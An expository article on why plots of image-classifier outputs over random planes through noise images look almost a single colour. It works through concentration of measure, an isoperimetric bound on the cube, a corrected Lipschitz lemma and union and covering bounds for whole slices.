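# Why random slices of input space show near-constant classifier outputs

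## What random slices of input space look like

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a category, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the coefficients in that arithmetic until the network returns the right category for most of a large set of example pictures. The trained network returns a category for any array of pixel values of the right size, even one that looks like television static. All the possible arrays make up the network's input space, and real photographs fill only a tiny part of it. To see what a network does in the rest, researchers plot its outputs on a flat, two-dimensional slice of the space. When they choose the slice at random, the plot is almost a single colour.

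### The classifier as a function

Most of the examples use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. When these numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each photograph is a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, with n = 3,072. Every point in the cube is also an image. One corner is solid black and the opposite corner is solid white, while nearly all other points look like static.

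For each point x, a CIFAR-10 network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability. The probability of any one class, say Frog, is a function f from the cube to the interval [0,1].

A classifier's output can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the label, while a shift of 0.01 can change the label when two classes are nearly tied. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports a test of Inception-v4, which sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, on 100 images of random noise. The leading class was Kite, with an average probability of only 0.084, and the top five classes together averaged 0.196. Kite's probability is far above the 0.001 that an even split would give each class, but it is still a weak preference, and a plot of the labels alone would not show that weakness.

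All the inputs that share a label form a decision region. Regions meet at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. In a two-dimensional plot, the boundary normally appears as curves between patches of colour.

The data manifold is the small, structured part of input space near which real examples lie. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and edges line up into shapes, but a random array has neither property. The word "manifold" is used more loosely here than in geometry, since nobody can write down an equation for the set of all plausible photographs. "Off-manifold" means far from anything that looks like the data.

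### How a slice is plotted

A slice is a low-dimensional flat piece of input space, usually a plane. The plotting method comes from Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, who use it to look for hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a network, spell out the steps:

1. Choose three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, and form the two difference vectors v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁.
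2. Turn these into perpendicular directions of length one. The first is e₁ = v₁/‖v₁‖. For the second, subtract from v₂ the part that runs along e₁, and divide what remains by its own length to get e₂.
3. Every point of the plane is now x₁ + a·e₁ + b·e₂ for some pair of numbers (a, b). Lay a grid over a rectangle of such pairs, large enough to contain all three images.
4. Convert each grid point back into a full image of n numbers, run the network on it, and colour the point by its label.

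Because e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular and of equal length, distances in a and b are true distances in input space. Somepalli and colleagues extend the rectangle about a tenth past the chosen images on each side, while Su and colleagues use a much wider window.

The plot depends almost entirely on which three images are chosen in step 1. A slice through three real photographs is a data slice, and its plot typically has several regions with clear boundaries between them. A random slice uses three images drawn without reference to the data. Every point inside the triangle between the three images is a weighted average of them, so if the images are noise, the points there are blends of noise. Near the edges of the rectangle, some pixel values fall below 0 or rise above 1, which puts those points slightly outside the cube.

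If every coordinate of two images is drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1], the expected squared difference per coordinate is 1/6, so the images lie about √(n/6) apart. For CIFAR-10 this distance is about 22.6, and it varies by only about one per cent from pair to pair. Any three noise images therefore form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the slices through them are all about the same size.

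### The 2022 plots

Somepalli and colleagues made random slices for six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Three were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image: DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The others were a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another; an MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but with simpler layers; and a plain fully connected network with five hidden layers. By default, they trained the networks for 100 passes through the training set, with random crops and mirror flips of the images.

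These are small models. The ViT had six layers and used 4 × 4 pixel patches. In the paper's comparison of training methods, the ViT reached about 75 per cent test accuracy with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and ResNet-18 reached 95 per cent.

One set of plots starts from photographs with shuffled pixels. Shuffling preserves the pixel values, and so the overall brightness, but destroys every shape. The main figure shows three such slices for each of ViT, DenseNet and ResNet-18. The first slice uses photographs of a dog, a frog and a horse; the second, a truck, an airplane and a cat; and the third, an airplane, a ship and a cat. Somepalli and colleagues describe the resulting regions as "extremely smooth and uniform with few interesting features". The figure's colour key lists only Frog, Bird and Automobile. Of the seven classes in the original photographs, only Frog is in the key,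 so the labels have little to do with what the photographs showed.

The supplement expands the figure to cover all six networks and more triplets. There, each network put the shuffled images into a limited set of classes, a slightly weaker finding than "one colour per network".

The second set of plots uses no photographs. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Three such images define the plane, and each network gets several new triplets. In the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, the regions are again "quite uniform for a given model". DenseNet labeled all of these images Bird, while ViT labeled them Frog or Automobile.

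The ViT result deserves more attention than the one clause it gets in the supplement, because it shows that decision boundaries do run through the noise, at least for this network. ViT labels some noise images Frog and others Automobile, so the label has to change somewhere on a straight line between the two kinds. "Uniform" therefore has to mean a few broad regions rather than no boundaries at all. DenseNet and ViT also gave different labels to the same kind of noise, although both were trained on the same photographs, so whatever makes the plots flat does not pick out one natural class for noise.

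The theorem in the 2022 paper applies to images whose pixels are drawn uniformly at random. It doesn't automatically cover shuffled photographs, which are not uniform draws from the cube. A shuffled picture of a night sky, for example, is still mostly dark. Explaining the flatness of the shuffled slices therefore requires either a broader theorem or a second cause.

The evidence for random slices is also purely visual. Somepalli and colleagues compared networks on data slices over 500 triplets with 2,500 grid points each, and counted connected regions over 1,000 triplets, but they published no such numbers for random slices. The plots look plain, but they don't show what fraction of random slices contains a boundary or how much the outputs vary within a single colour.

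### Noise inputs on other networks

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, measured something close to the missing numbers, though on single noise images instead of planes. They drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training data and counted the labels the networks assigned, using 100 noise images for the CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for the ImageNet ones.

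| Network | Training data | Most common labels for noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | CIFAR-10 | cat 100% |
| DiaResNet164 | CIFAR-10 | cat 77%, bird 23% |
| PyramidNet110 | CIFAR-10 | cat 95%, bird 5% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | bird 100% |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail 99.3% |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | doormat 98.9%, sandbar 1.0% |
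| ResNet50 | ImageNet | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7%, tennis ball 3.8% |

The ImageNet rows are more striking because these networks choose among 1,000 classes and their usual input of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates. Three of the four still assign more than 90 per cent of the noise images to one class. The fourth, ResNet50, assigns four fifths of them to its most common class.

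Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, had earlier found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all noise images bird. The result held after retraining from different starting weights and after a switch to VGG-16, and Dai concluded that the label probably comes from the dataset. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the DenseNet40 in the table learned from the same dataset and labelled every noise image cat. Dai also trained a network to tell only cats from dogs. It labelled every noise image cat, but its labels for real photographs of other things varied. It labelled 93 per cent of ships and 59 per cent of deer as cats, and 72.5 per cent of horses as dogs.

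The kind of noise affects the result. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test with a million noise patterns built from Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches with soft edges. ResNet152, another ImageNet network, assigned the patterns to just over half of the 1,000 classes. The exact count isn't very informative because the patterns were only 32 × 32 pixels, well below the size of the network's training images. Still, a little spatial structure seems to be enough to prevent the single-label result.

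*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) approached the same question through research on explanations. Researchers often test whether a pixel mattered to a prediction by replacing it with a "baseline" value that is supposed to carry no information, such as noise, a flat colour or shuffled pixels. An image made only of baseline values ought to give nearly equal scores for every class in an ImageNet network. For most of the baselines tested, the network instead predicted particular classes with high confidence. Inception-v4 predicted Kite with low confidence, so the near-constant value can be high for one network and low for another.

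None of this quite repeats the 2022 experiment on current architectures. The recent two-dimensional work starts from real images. Su and colleagues plot planes through clean photographs. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, study newer designs, including ViT-B/16, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but on surfaces stretched between four photographs with the same label. They also mention that an untrained network with random weights predicts one class for almost every input, so they had to subtract each class's average score before they could find several regions to compare. This bears directly on random slices because it shows that a network can give nearly constant labels without having learned anything, even on real photographs.

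### The explanation by smoothness

Somepalli and colleagues give a reason for the flat plots that applies well beyond CIFAR-10. They call the uniformity an "inevitable consequence" of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces a slowly varying function is close to its median at almost every point. They support this with a short lemma and conclude that any smoothly varying network "will assume nearly constant outputs over most of input space".

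"Smoothly" has a precise meaning here. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the largest change in output per unit of distance in the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

A classifier whose input is a single pixel, with brightness x from 0 to 1, could have the output f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−40(x − 0.5))) for the class "bright". This S-shaped curve rises from 0.018 at x = 0.4 to 0.982 at x = 0.6, so nearly all of the change happens in the middle fifth of the range. The curve is steepest at x = 0.5, where its slope is 10, so K = 10. K depends only on this steepest point, even though the function barely changes over the other four-fifths of the range. A function that jumps straight from 0 to 1 has no finite K.

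Opposite corners of the cube are √n apart, or about 55 for CIFAR-10, so the lemma uses the scaled constant L = K√n, which bounds the change in output across the full diagonal. A network with K = 0.1 has L of about 5.5.

A function this smooth can still vary widely across a slice. Two noise images are about 22.6 apart, so K = 0.1 would allow the output to change by 2.26 between them, which is more than its full range of 0 to 1. The Lipschitz condition alone would therefore permit a slice full of stripes. If such slices are rare, it must be because of how volume is distributed in a high-dimensional cube, which the lemma is meant to describe.

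The explanation can fail at several separate points:

- **Is the theorem right?** The lemma comes with an explicit probability bound, and both the proof and the constants in it need checking.
- **Does it cover slices?** It concerns one random image. A plot contains thousands of points, and once the three corners are in place all the others follow from them, so they are nothing like independent draws.
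- **Are real networks smooth enough?** The lemma assumes a value of L and doesn't supply one. If trained networks have a large L, the bound is true and empty, and something else must be flattening the plots. There are other candidates: *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data.
- **What does a uniform slice hide?** "Most of input space" refers to volume, and photographs have almost none of it. A network could have intricate boundaries around every image that anyone will ever show it and still produce a plain green square.

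## The theorem for a single random input

### Why an average barely varies

If each of an image's 3,072 numbers is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness is nearly always close to 0.5, even though it could be anything from 0 (solid black) to 1 (solid white). High and low values mostly cancel, and an average of 0.55 would require thousands of independent draws to skew high together. One uniform number has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or about 0.29, and averaging n independent numbers divides the standard deviation by √n. Average brightness therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.005, and 95 per cent of noise images have an average between 0.49 and 0.51.

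Average brightness is also a very smooth function of the image. Raising every pixel by the same amount increases it fastest, and even then a move of length d changes the average by only d/√n. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore K = 1/√n, about 0.018 here, and its scaled constant is L = 1. A function that returns the value of one chosen pixel is much steeper, with K = 1 and L of about 55. Over noise images, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no matter how many pixels the image has.

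The argument for neural networks is geometric, because nobody can write a network's output as a sum of small independent contributions. If a set of images fills half the cube, more than 99 per cent of the cube lies within a distance of 1 of that set, whatever its shape. For comparison, two noise images are typically about 22.6 apart. One such set is the half of the cube where the Frog output is lowest. Almost every other noise image is within a distance of 1 of that half, and the output can rise by at most K over that distance. The same reasoning from the half where the output is highest shows that it can't fall far either.

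### From the sphere to the cube

The observation about averages is older than the general theory. In *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, Ledoux traces it to Émile Borel, who noted in 1914 that nearly all of a high-dimensional cube lies close to the cross-section through its centre perpendicular to the main diagonal, where "close" means within a small fraction of √n. This is the law of large numbers in geometric form.

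In 1919, Paul Lévy extended the result from averages to arbitrary continuous functions on the surface of a sphere. Lévy's inequality bounds the share of the sphere on which such a function differs from its median by more than a given amount, and this bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Ledoux summarizes the result as "functions with small oscillations are almost constant".

Ledoux dates the real start of the subject to 1970, when Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem. That theorem guarantees that every high-dimensional convex body has a slice through its centre that is almost an ellipsoid. Milman picked the slice at random and showed that most choices work. So the subject has involved featureless random slices from the start, though Milman's were slices of solid bodies rather than of a classifier's input space.

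Christer Borell proved the version for Gaussian noise in 1974, as did Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson. In *On Concentration of Measure on the Cube*, Bobkov (2010) derives the cube version from the Gaussian one in a few lines and credits the derivation to a 1976 paper by Tsirelson, Ildar Ibragimov and Sudakov.

### The isoperimetric inequality on the cube

For a set A inside the cube, write A(ε) for all the points of the cube within a distance ε of A. The isoperimetric inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of A(ε) that depends only on the volume of A and on ε. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z, and let α be the number for which Φ(α) equals the volume of A. Then

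vol A(ε) ≥ Φ(α + √(2π)·ε).

The bound does not depend on the dimension n. If A has half the volume, α is 0, and the right-hand side at ε = 1 is Φ(2.51), or 0.994. This is the source of the figure of "more than 99 per cent".

Somepalli and colleagues took the inequality from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, who needed it to study adversarial perturbations. The proof starts from the Gaussian case, where the exact answer is known. Among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows the slowest. Expanding the half-space {z₁ ≤ α} by a distance r gives {z₁ ≤ α + r}, which has probability Φ(α + r). Any other set of probability Φ(α) grows to at least that. The rest of the proof carries this fact over to the cube:

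1. Take a vector z of n independent standard Gaussian numbers and apply Φ to each one. Each Φ(zᵢ) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the result T(z) is a uniform random point of the cube.
2. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, which is greatest at its centre, where it equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The map T therefore shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5.
3. Let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that T sends into A. Because T turns Gaussian noise into uniform noise, the Gaussian probability of B equals the volume of A, which is Φ(α).
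4. Any vector within √(2π)·ε of B lands within ε of A. The volume of A(ε) is therefore at least the Gaussian probability of B after an expansion by √(2π)·ε.
5. By the Gaussian inequality, that probability is at least Φ(α + √(2π)·ε).

The factor √(2π) is thus the reciprocal of the bell curve's peak height. The map is unnecessary when the noise is already Gaussian, as in Menn and colleagues' label counts. If that noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel and the pixel values aren't clipped, the factor is 1/σ instead of √(2π).

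Step 2 weakens the inequality, because T shrinks most distances by more than √(2π). The inequality is still tight for very small ε and a set with half the volume. If a plane parallel to one of the cube's faces cuts the cube in half, the cut has area 1, so a layer of thickness ε adds a volume of ε, exactly what the formula gives for small ε. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) cites a 1972 proof by Hadwiger that no set with half the cube's volume has a smaller boundary. It also shows that for every other volume strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum boundary is larger than the Gaussian formula gives, and that this gap does not vanish as n grows.

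The slowest-growing shape changes with the size of the expansion. At ε = 0.5, the half-cube has grown to fill the whole cube. A region bounded by a cut at right angles to the main diagonal grows faster at first, but at ε = 0.5 it still leaves about 4 per cent of a high-dimensional cube uncovered. Shafahi and colleagues use an inequality that doesn't require identifying the slowest-growing shape. At ε = 0.5, it allows for up to 10.5 per cent of the cube to remain uncovered.

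One more step gives the formula that the lemma uses. For any z > 0, the Gaussian tail satisfies

1 − Φ(z) < e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

With z = √(2π)·ε, the exponent z²/2 becomes πε² and the denominator becomes 2πε. So if A fills at least half the cube, the volume outside A(ε) is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

### The lemma and its proof

Let f be a function from the cube to [0,1] with scaled Lipschitz constant L, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)·‖x − y‖, and let m be its median over the cube. Lemma 2.1 of Somepalli and colleagues, with its exponent corrected, is that a uniform random image x satisfies |f(x) − m| ≤ t with probability at least

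1 − L·e^(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The proof by Somepalli and colleagues applies the isoperimetric inequality twice:

1. Let A be the set of images where f is at most m. By the definition of the median, A fills at least half the cube.
2. Expand A by ε = t√n/L. This is the distance over which f can change by at most t.
3. Every image x in A(ε) has some y in A within that distance. Since f(y) ≤ m, it follows that f(x) ≤ m + t.
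4. By the isoperimetric inequality, the images outside A(ε) have a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only these can have an output above m + t.
5. Repeat the argument with the set where f is at least m. The images with an output below m − t have at most the same volume.
6. An image that misses the band around the median is either above it or below it, so add the two volumes. Doubling e^(−πε²)/(2πε) and substituting ε = t√n/L gives the bound.

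The proof doesn't require f to be a neural network. It doesn't use layers, training or data, so an untrained network with the same L would get the same guarantee. The lemma can therefore cover all six architectures, but it can't explain any difference between them. Ledoux presents the same argument for any space with a distance and a probability distribution. For this argument, the spaces differ only in how much volume can lie further than ε from a set that holds half of it.

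The lemma also does not determine m. DenseNet's Bird and Cat outputs each have a median over noise, and the theorem does not show which median is higher.

### The exponent is π, not 2π

In print, the lemma has e^(−2πnt²/L²) where the version above has e^(−πnt²/L²). The printed bound is much stronger, and it is wrong.

The mistake comes from the last step of Shafahi and colleagues' appendix proof of the cube inequality, which uses a tail formula with e^(−t²) where the Gaussian curve has e^(−t²/2). Substituting √(2π)·ε then gives 2πε² instead of πε². Elsewhere in the paper, including the introduction, they use the correct π. Somepalli and colleagues adopted the 2π version in their lemma and most of its proof. In the last line, they add the two failure probabilities, which should double the bound without changing the exponent, but the exponent drops from 2π to π. This second mistake cancels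 the first, so the proof ends with a correct formula that differs from the lemma.

Other authors give the constant as π. Bobkov derives it using the same map. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) restate the adversarial theorem of Shafahi and colleagues with e^(−πε²)/(2πε), and say in a footnote that this corrects a typo.

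Average brightness, which has L = 1 and a median of 0.5, is a counterexample to the printed lemma. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the lemma would cap the probability of a brightness more than 0.05 away from 0.5 at 1.3 × 10⁻²². The actual probability is about 7 × 10⁻²², more than five times that limit. *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev, 2023) provides more general evidence. It gives upper and lower bounds on how far apart two regions of a given volume can be in a high-dimensional cube. These bounds imply that the best possible constant in the exponent lies between π and 6, so the lemma's 2π, about 6.28, is too large.

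The correction makes little difference, because halving the exponent has roughly the same effect as widening the band around the median by a factor of √2. The central claim of Somepalli and colleagues, that a sufficiently smooth function is nearly constant over most of the cube, still holds, but the correction changes how smooth the function must be.

### The numbers for a CIFAR-10 image

For n = 3,072 and t = 0.05, the table gives the largest failure probability that each version of the bound allows. An image counts as a failure if its output is more than 0.05 from the median. The last column uses the Gaussian tail itself, 2·(1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε)), instead of the simplifying formula.

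| L | K | As printed (2π) | Corrected (π) | Exact Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 1.3 × 10⁻²² | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 0.036 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

With L = 1 the failure probability is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹², so in practice nobody sampling noise images would find an exception. With L = 10 the corrected bound is 0.90, which is practically worthless, because an output spread evenly from 0 to 1 would also miss the band around its median 90 per cent of the time. The exact tail gives a stronger bound here, guaranteeing that about half of all noise images land inside the band, but that is still too few to guarantee a plot in a single colour.

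The bound goes from certainty to almost no guarantee within a tenfold increase in L, because the exponent depends on L squared. L must be below about 2.7 to guarantee that 99 per cent of noise images stay within 0.05 of the median.

That is a demanding requirement for a classifier. No two points of the cube are more than √n apart, so any output that reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else has L of at least 1, and L can equal 1 only if the two points are opposite corners. The first row of the table is therefore the best possible case for such a classifier. Suppose a network gives Frog a probability of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.1 for another ten units away. K must then be at least 0.08 and L at least 4.4. At those values, even the exact tail allows the output to differ from the median by more than 0.05 on 12 per cent of noise images.

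The bound above applies to one output, but a CIFAR-10 network has ten, each with its own median. The probability that any of them differs from its median by more than t is at most the sum of the ten individual probabilities, which is below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when L = 1 for every class. If one class has a median more than 2t above all the others, every noise image outside that fraction gets the same label. If the top two medians are closer than that, the label can switch between those two classes even though every output is nearly constant. Such near-ties could explain why ViT labels some noise images Frog and others Automobile.

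### The same bound without the dimension

The scaled constant L makes the lemma look like a statement about high dimensions, since n stands in the exponent and the failure probability falls exponentially as n grows. Substituting L = K√n removes n altogether:

P(|f(x) − m| > t) ≤ K·e^(−πt²/K²) / (πt).

The exact tail shows that the distance between an output and the median is no more spread out than it would be for a Gaussian with standard deviation K/√(2π), or about 0.4K. At least 99 per cent of random images have an output within 1.03K of the median. Both bounds are the same for a cube with ten dimensions as for one with ten million, which is why Bobkov calls the property "dimension free".

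So whether a higher resolution makes a network more nearly constant depends on what stays fixed as the resolution rises. If K is 0.1 for both a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet image of 150,528 coordinates, the probability that the output strays by more than 0.05 is at most 0.21 in both cases. If L stays at 5.5 instead, K falls from 0.1 for CIFAR-10 to 0.014 for ImageNet, and the bound drops below 10⁻¹⁷. Holding L fixed assumes that the network's output changes less per unit of distance as the cube gets bigger. The lemma gives no reason to expect this of a trained network.

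With K fixed, the cube still grows with n. The typical distance between two random images, √(n/6), rises from 22.6 for CIFAR-10 to 158 for the ImageNet size. (This is the root-mean-square distance, which is slightly above the mean. For n = 6, √(n/6) is 1, while MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* gives an exact mean of 0.969.) By the theorem, the root-mean-square change in output between two CIFAR-10-sized noise images is at most 0.56K, about 40 times less than the 22.6K that the Lipschitz condition alone would allow. This limit is proportional to K, so the output is flat only relative to K and can still vary a lot if K is large.

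Pestov (2007), in *An axiomatic approach to intrinsic dimension of a dataset*, describes this contrast with two terms. The characteristic size of a space is the median distance between two random points. The observable diameter, an idea from the geometer Mikhail Gromov, is how far apart the points look when measured only with functions that have K = 1. Formally, it is the smallest D such that every such function gives two random points values less than D apart, except with some very small probability. For an exception probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the cube's observable diameter is at most about 5.2 in every dimension, while its characteristic size grows without limit. Pestov defines the "curse of dimensionality", in which measurements no longer distinguish data points, as a small observable diameter relative to the characteristic size.

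The bounds of Ismailov and colleagues also let us use the theorem to find a minimum value of K from a network's outputs. Two individual images can be as much as √n apart, but two regions that each hold 1 per cent of the cube's volume are never more than about 1.86 apart, whatever the dimension. Suppose a network's Frog output is above 0.9 on 1 per cent of noise images and below 0.1 on another 1 per cent. Somewhere the output has to change by at least 0.8 over a distance of at most about 1.86, so K is at least 0.43. If outputs vary this much over uniform noise, we therefore know, without computing any slopes, that the network is too steep for the lemma to guarantee near-constant outputs.

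The reverse inference fails, because a steep function can still be almost constant. Bobkov gives the example of the largest coordinate, which for a noise image is its brightest value. This function has K = 1, as does the value of one chosen pixel. The chosen pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 0.4. The brightest value in a CIFAR-10-sized noise image is above 0.998 more than 99 per cent of the time, and its standard deviation is less than a thousandth of the same bound. A trained network with K = 1 could resemble either function, so if its plots over noise were flat, the lemma would not explain why.

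## From one random input to a whole slice

The lemma covers a single image of uniform noise. A plot contains thousands of images, and only the three at the corners of the triangle are uniform noise. Every other image is a mixture of those three and follows a different distribution, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly. The lemma also bounds the chance of a large deviation at only one point, but a plot is uniform only if the deviation is small at every point.

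### Mixtures have lower contrast

Every point in a slice has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the corner images and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Inside the triangle, all three weights are between 0 and 1. Each value in the mixture still averages 0.5, but its variance is (a² + b² + c²)/12 instead of 1/12, because high values in one corner image are often averaged with low values in another.

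An image's contrast is the standard deviation of its pixel values. A mixture has a contrast of about 0.289s, where s = √(a² + b² + c²). For CIFAR-10, the mixture lies about 16s from the mid-grey image, in which every value is 0.5.

| Point on the slice | Weights | s | Contrast | Distance from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the triangle | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.289 | 16.0 |
| Midpoint of a side | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.71 | 0.204 | 11.3 |
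| Centroid | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.58 | 0.167 | 9.2 |
| Far corner of the plotted rectangle | −0.65, 0.55, 1.1 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 22.3 |

The last row uses the rectangle of Somepalli and colleagues, whose upper corners lie well outside the triangle.

These values barely change from one random triplet to the next. Klartag (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* that a vector with many independent coordinates has a nearly fixed length. By that calculation, the standard deviation of the distance from mid-grey for uniform noise of CIFAR-10 size is at most 1.6 per cent of the distance, and the actual figure is about 0.8 per cent.

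The middle of every random slice therefore consists of images that uniform sampling practically never produces. By the isoperimetric inequality, a uniform noise image has a contrast below 0.2 with probability less than 10⁻³⁰, yet about half of the triangle has a contrast that low. The lemma's claim about "most of input space" thus does not cover the middle of the plot.

### Why random slices resemble one another

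A version of the lemma does hold at each point of the slice. For fixed weights, the output at that point is a function of the three random corner images, which together form one random point in a cube with 3n coordinates.

If the corner images move by distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, the mixture moves by at most |a|d₁ + |b|d₂ + |c|d₃. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most s·√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²), and the square root is the distance moved in the larger cube. The output therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most sK as a function on that cube. The isoperimetric inequality works for any number of coordinates, so

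P(|f(ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃) − m(a, b, c)| > t) ≤ 2·(1 − Φ(√(2π)·t/(sK))),

where m(a, b, c) is the median output over all random triplets at those weights.

Inside the triangle, s is at most 1, so the bound is never worse than at the corners. With L = 5, the output differs from its median by more than 0.05 on at most 16 per cent of triplets at a corner, and on at most 1.6 per cent at the centroid. Outside the triangle, s can exceed 1, which weakens the bound. Some pixel values also leave the range from 0 to 1 there, so the bound holds only if the network stays equally smooth outside the cube.

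The medians m(a, b, c) depend on the network and the weights a, b and c, but not on the triplet. If the network is smooth enough, all random slices must look like the plot of m(a, b, c). This plot is symmetric because the three corner images come from the same distribution, so swapping two weights leaves the median unchanged. It can have a spot in the middle or a ring, but it can't have different colours at different corners.

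### A smooth function with a pattern in every slice

Nothing so far forces the common picture to be flat. Consider the function

f(x) = ‖x − ½‖/√n,

where ½ stands for the mid-grey image. Moving the image by a distance d changes ‖x − ½‖ by at most d, so K = 1/√n and L = 1. This is the same scaled constant as average brightness has, and the lemma guarantees that f is almost constant over uniform noise. But for noise and its mixtures, f is simply the contrast. It is about 0.289 at the corners of every random triangle and 0.167 at the centroid. For CIFAR-10-sized images, this difference of 0.122 is about 50 times the standard deviation of f over triplets at either point.

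The same function can produce a decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network gives "high contrast" a probability of 0.5 + (f(x) − 0.2) and gives "low contrast" the rest. These probabilities are valid because f stays between 0 and 0.5, and each still has L = 1. The network labels almost every noise image "high contrast", but in every random slice the label changes on a circle around the centroid with a radius of about 6.1. The circle just fits inside the triangle, whose sides are about 22.6 long, and encloses 53 per cent of the triangle's area.

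The average output of a function with the same L cannot change much more than contrast does between a corner and the centroid. If we squeeze a noise image's pixel values towards mid-grey, keeping their order, until they have the distribution found at the centroid, the result is statistically the same as a centroid of three noise images. But it lies only about 0.128√n from the original image, or 7.1 for CIFAR-10. The average output at the centroid can therefore differ from the average at a corner by at most 0.128L, and contrast comes close to this limit.

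The size of the common pattern thus depends on L, while the random differences between slices depend on K, which is √n times smaller. The flatness of a slice through noise images therefore depends on dimension, even though the bound for a single noise image does not. If K stays at 0.1, the bound on the random differences at a corner doesn't change with resolution, but the limit on the pattern grows from 0.71 for CIFAR-10 to 4.9 for an ImageNet input of 150,528 coordinates. An output can only vary by 1, so a limit of 4.9 excludes nothing.

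### All the points at once

The bound at fixed weights applies to a single point, but a slice contains many. If each point misses its median with probability at most p, the probability that at least one of N points misses is at most Np. This union bound doesn't require the points to be independent, so it holds even though three corner images determine the whole plot.

For a grid of 2,500 points inside the triangle, with L = 1 and t = 0.05, each output has a probability of at most 3.7 × 10⁻¹² of being more than 0.05 from its median. The probability that any of the 2,500 outputs is that far off is therefore at most about 10⁻⁸. It would still be below 0.2 per cent if every grid point were as far out as the rectangle's upper corners. At L = 2, the single-point bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying it by 2,500 gives more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for the whole grid.

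The union bound is wasteful here because it treats neighbouring points as if each were a fresh chance of failure. Grid points in a 50 × 50 plot are about half a unit apart. With L = 1, the outputs at two neighbours can't differ by more than about 0.01, so if one is close to its median, the other must be nearly as close. A covering argument uses this fact to handle every point of the slice, including the infinitely many that the grid leaves out:

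1. Choose a finite set of points, called a net, so that every point of the triangle is close to one of them. Dividing each side into 50 equal parts gives a triangular grid of 1,326 points, and no point of the triangle is more than about 0.26 from the nearest one.
2. Apply the union bound to the net with a tolerance of 0.04. For L = 1, the probability that any net point misses is at most 4 × 10⁻⁵.
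3. Take any other point and its nearest net point. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference between their outputs to 0.005.
4. The medians at the two points also differ by at most about 0.005, because the outputs differ by no more than that in almost every triplet.
5. Add the three amounts. Every output in the triangle is within 0.05 of its own median.

Extending the guarantee from one random input to a whole slice lowers the limit on L surprisingly little. For a 99 per cent guarantee at t = 0.05, the limit is about 2.7 for one noise image, about 1.5 for 2,500 grid points and about 1.3 for the entire triangle. A classifier whose output reaches both 0 and 1 needs an L of at least 1, so the guarantee for the entire triangle covers such a classifier only if its L is between 1 and about 1.3.

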